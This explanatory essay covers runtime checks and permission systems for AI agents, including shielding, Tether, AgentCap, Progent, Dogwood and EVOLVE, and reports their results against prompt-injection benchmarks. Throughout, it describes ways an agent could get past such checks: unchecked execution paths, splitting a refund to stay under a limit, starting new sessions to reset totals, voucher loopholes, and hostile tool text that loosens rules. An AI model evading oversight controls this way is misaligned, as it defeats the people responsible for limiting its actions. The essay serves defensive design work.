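If the first three conditions fail somewhere in a share b of tasks, the violation rate can be as high as b. Measuring b for one version doesn't help much because the next edit can change it, so the conditions have to hold by construction for every version.

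### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, this approach is called shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the check, or shield, from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

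A check that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 103. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, a set of states that records what the rule depends on, such as how recently the valve moved.
2. Write a model that includes everything the environment might do. It can be coarse. The tank's model needs the range of each flow but nothing about the heater.
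3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment makes any move the model permits and the agent then chooses an action. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region W, the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. Start with all safe states, and remove any state in which some move by the environment leaves the agent no action that stays within the set. Repeat until nothing changes.

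In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where δ gives the next state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that at least one action always remains and that the rule holds as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that a shield can't forbid less without risking a violation in some environment that fits the model. None of this depends on the learning algorithm.

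The shield can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one. The learner may then keep proposing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues leave the shield in place after training. A self-improving agent may likewise come to rely on its check and be dangerous without it.

### Does every action reach the check?

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and eight deployment designs, seven of which include a check. Five of the paths bypass every check outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. On these paths, a tool reads or writes files directly, a local helper program forwards a request, a scheduler runs a job later, a process keeps running after the call that started it ends, or a tool server sends a request back to the agent.

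Fifteen fixed actions were run on real products, and each product's log was compared with the kernel's record. One setup combined a check inside the agent's software with one at a gateway in front of its tool servers. Together they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. A product that works inside the kernel checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs.

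The refund agent's batch program could use such a path. If the agent's code has the payment service's password, the program can pay without going through the gateway. The best remedy is to give the password only to the check, so that every payment has to go through it. This works because a single service makes all the payments, whereas a coding agent can do harm in many more places.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built *Tether*, a check for coding agents that run arbitrary commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls, and holds network requests until the rules allow them. If everything the command did is allowed, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them. The rules apply to observed effects, so a program can't hide an upload behind a harmless name.

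### The split refund

Suppose the refund agent writes a tool that splits a $300 refund into two payments of $150. A rule that considers one payment at a time allows both. The check therefore needs a running total. If the agent has already paid S on the task without approval, the check allows a further payment x only if

S + x ≤ 200.

The first payment brings S to 150. The second would bring it to 300, so the check blocks it.

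Cedar, a rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each request on its own, so it can't express this rule unless another program supplies the total. Rules in AWS's newer language, Dogwood, can depend on earlier events, such as whether a manager gave an approval, how often the agent called a tool, or how much it has paid in total.

The total also needs to include every payment for an order, no matter when it is made. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for its hosted version of Dogwood, each session has its own history, which starts empty, and the caller supplies the session's ID. No condition can look back more than 24 hours. An agent could therefore pay the second $150 in a new session or two days later. Changing these rules also resets the total, because it ends the open sessions. The shop should instead keep each order's total in the payment service's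 records, where no edit to the agent can reset it.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed permission for each requested action. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. If the shop also tied each permission to an order and an amount, the refund agent couldn't use the approval for the television refund to refund the lamp.

Some rules need information that the payment system doesn't have. The shop's check could not enforce "refund only damaged goods", because an order number and an amount don't show whether the lamp was broken.

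### Out-of-date information

Even a correctly calculated total can be out of date when a rule checks it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check and all three pass. If it adds up requests, it blocks the third. Privy, a digital wallet provider, warns that its own totals update only after a transaction has been signed, and describes such caps as meant for "disaster prevention, not strict real-time enforcement".

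If the refund agent sends both $150 payments at once, S may still be zero when each is checked. The check has to handle requests for the same order one at a time, add x to S when it allows the payment, and subtract x only if the payment fails.

The check also has to read approvals from the managers' system at the moment of payment. If it relied on a stored copy, it would repeat the failures in the authorization experiments, where programs acted on permissions that someone had since withdrawn. In the same step, it should mark the approval as used so that it can't authorize a second payment.

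### After the check blocks an action

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule specifies what happens instead of the blocked action. The agent can stop, ask a person, carry out a predefined action or have a language model reconsider. With the last option, the outcome again depends on a model.

The refund agent can always hold a payment and ask a manager, so its check doesn't need to plan ahead as the water tank's shield does. It would need to if the shop added a second rule, to pay every valid claim within 14 days. If managers always answer within three days, the check must make sure the agent asks by day 11. If they can take any amount of time, no check can guarantee that the agent follows both rules.

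Rules can also conflict when no deadline is involved. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that analyses a set of rules before use. It found that their customer-service agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another ruled out.

Checking every action can also leave work partly completed. If a batch program pays the first two of three $90 refunds and the check blocks the third, the customer has $180 and a confusing message. Tether can discard file changes but can't reverse a completed bank transfer, so the shop should check the whole batch before the first payment.

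With a working check, an unsafe edit causes delays instead of violations. In 10,000 tasks, the check would block about 20 payments from the starting version and about 218 from the candidate with the batch program, and a manager would have to review each one. The shop can also use the number of blocks to estimate, with no extra testing, how a version would behave without the check.

Blocking an action can even help the agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports cases where small Python checks of tool arguments and database records stopped mistaken changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

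### Permission systems for language-model agents

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow messages only to a certain person, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. AgentCap's rules can also require certain steps to come first, forbid combinations of permissions, and trace where an argument came from, so AgentCap can reject a payment whose recipient appears only in an untrusted document.

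CaMeL, an earlier system, derives permissions from the user's request and controls how data flows between steps. *ActGov* (2026) limits each task to the tools it needs and uses a language model only to extract facts for the rules, such as the source of an argument. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can follow chains of dependent events across several agents.

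The table gives measured results for four systems. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, documents and other material that an agent reads.

| System | What the rules can use | Effect on unsafe actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | An event and conditions on it | Prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions | Milliseconds of delay |
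| Progent, Shi and colleagues | Tool names and arguments | Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 68% of tasks solved without an attack, in AgentCap's comparison |
| AgentCap, Suresh and Gao | Also earlier steps, sources of arguments and call budgets | Successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 | 78% of tasks solved in the same comparison, against about 81% with no check; under 0.2 ms per operation |
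| Tether, Sistla and colleagues | Observed effects, and labels that follow data from file to file | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope | Blocked 4.7% of harmless runs; tracing slowed the experiments |

Most of these figures are success rates of deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often an agent violates a constraint in normal work. An attack can also succeed without breaking any written rule. Suresh and Gao attribute AgentCap's remaining failures to attacks that only needed the agent to answer with a certain text, and to arguments and data fields that the rules didn't cover. With GPT-5.4, none of 949 attacks succeeded. Many of these attempts reuse the same tasks and attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 949 independent samples, which would rule out success rates above about 0.3%.

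The number of tasks lost depends heavily on who writes the rules. In the comparison with AgentCap, a language model wrote Progent's rules for each task and often allowed only the arguments it had anticipated. People wrote AgentCap's rules from the tool descriptions and typical tasks. AgentCap still reduced success on harmless tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points across two models and two benchmarks. Rules written by a model can also miss dangers. In Wang and colleagues' tests with household robots, OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that were right in 96% of the cases they flagged but caught only 71% of the hazards.

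Tether's perfect score applies to runs in which every action happened in the foreground and had effects Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues refined their rules on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on new tasks. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's rules, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

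False alarms matter most when violations are rare. A check with a 4.7% false-alarm rate, applied to the refund agent's 10,000 tasks, would block about 469 harmless tasks along with the 20 violations. The shop's own check should raise far fewer false alarms, because it compares exact amounts with exact records.

### What a new tool requires

Checking an action that uses a new tool requires knowing what the tool does. The simplest method is to have the agent declare the tool's effects, for example "pays refunds on one order". But the agent also writes the tool, and either the tool or the declaration may be wrong. A declaration is only useful if the harness enforces it by giving the tool no permissions beyond those its declared effects require.

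It's safer to start with no permissions. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system for running scripts in a language that has no built-in access to the computer. A script can act only through operations the system provides, and a Cedar policy must authorise each one. If the batch-refund program were such a script, each of its payments would go through the shop's existing check. The first two $90 refunds would bring the total to $180, and the check would block the third. The shop wouldn't need a new rule, no matter how the agent combined the existing operations.

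#### Proving that the code is safe

The shop could also verify the tool's code with a complete proof that involves no language model. Suppose the batch program keeps a total T, which starts at zero, and pays an item of price x without approval only if T + x ≤ 200. After each such payment, it adds x to T. T is at most 200 at the start and after every payment, so one call can never pay more than $200 without approval, whatever list it receives.

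But the proof covers only a single call. If the agent calls the program twice with $150 each time, T starts from zero both times and the customer receives $300. For the proof to cover the whole task, the program would have to read the total from the payment service's records. The shop would also need such a proof for every new tool. Banerjee and colleagues' SEVerA aims to make this kind of verified code practical.

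For most organizations, it makes more sense to verify the check on actions, which is small and rarely changes, than to verify every update. Sistla and colleagues did this for Tether's benchmark policy, which has 24 rules. They proved seven properties, including that secret data never reaches an outside server. The proofs hold for sequences of actions of any length. Language models helped write the proofs, but the proof checker Lean verified every step and would have rejected an invalid proof.

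The proofs assume that Tether correctly translates system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload". The researchers tested this translation with randomly generated programs and with an agent that tried to get around the check. At first, 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded, partly because Tether didn't track hard links, which give one file several names. After three iterations of Tether, none of the attacks succeeded.

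### Checks that evolve

A fixed check can also become outdated as the agent learns. Suppose the refund agent finds that the check blocks large payments but doesn't cover vouchers. If an edit made the agent offer a $350 voucher immediately, the edit would earn good ratings and the check would allow the voucher. Chen and colleagues point out that passing a control shows compliance only with the requirements the control represents at that time. One possible response is to let the check learn too.

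*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, called EVOLVE. When EVOLVE encounters a new risk, a language model writes a small program to detect it. EVOLVE merges this program with similar earlier ones, audits the result, repairs any faults, and stores it for later use. Across three benchmarks and four models, it scored 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms. The best existing method on each benchmark scored considerably lower on average.

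Averaged over two models, more than 20% of the new guardrail programs contained security weaknesses. The audit reduced this share from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. A language model judged which programs had weaknesses, so the true shares may differ.

With a check like this, the shop still has to evaluate updates, but to the check instead of the agent. If each audited program independently had a 1.9% chance of containing a weakness, a library of 20 would have about a 32% chance of containing at least one. Not every weakness would lead to an unapproved payment, but the shop would need tests and an error budget to find out how many would.

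Changes that only make the check stricter are an exception and don't need a test. If the new rules allow nothing that the old rules blocked, every sequence of actions they allow was already safe, so the constraint still holds. In Progent, a language model proposes changes to the rules during a task, and a solver determines whether each change could allow additional calls. Stricter rules take effect automatically, while looser ones need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

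*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver detects any change that loosens them, and Progent can refuse it automatically or ask a person to review it. However, Progent also has a setting that approves every change, which would let the attack through.

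The refund shop could combine a fixed check with an evolving one and require both to allow each payment. In Tether, a policy can include another as a requirement, and Sistla and colleagues prove that no added rule can override the included policy. The evolving check could then block vouchers that look suspicious, but it could never permit an unapproved payment of $300. It would have to run without permission to make payments itself, since a flaw in its code could otherwise cause the harm it was meant to prevent. It could still block too much, including the requests to managers that serve as the safe alternative.

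### Constraints that a runtime check can't enforce

A runtime check can enforce a constraint only if a violation is visible at a definite point in a single sequence of actions. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" can't be enforced this way, because an answer could always come later. A three-day deadline would make a violation visible, but blocking actions doesn't produce an answer, so the shop would need a program that passes unanswered requests to a person before the deadline.

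Checking every action also can't enforce constraints that compare several possible sequences. Suppose the shop requires that a customer's name never affect the decision. Detecting a violation would require knowing how the agent would have treated the same claim under another name, but the log contains only what happened. The shop can test this by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in the name, but the result applies only to the version tested, and an edit can invalidate it.

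Fairness over many cases poses a related problem. If the agent refuses 30% of claims from one region and 10% from another, a running count will reveal the gap. But no single refusal is the violation, and if the check blocks the next refusal to narrow the gap, the agent may pay an invalid claim.

Honesty is difficult to check because doing so requires understanding text. A check can compare "your refund has been sent" with the payment records, but it has no record to compare with "this is the best offer we can make". Sistla and colleagues face the same problem with code, where an agent allowed to edit a file may write something harmful in it. They suggest adding a language model to classify such content, but the guarantee then holds only if the classifier is right. As with the detector in a test, any edit to the agent can change the classifier's error rate.
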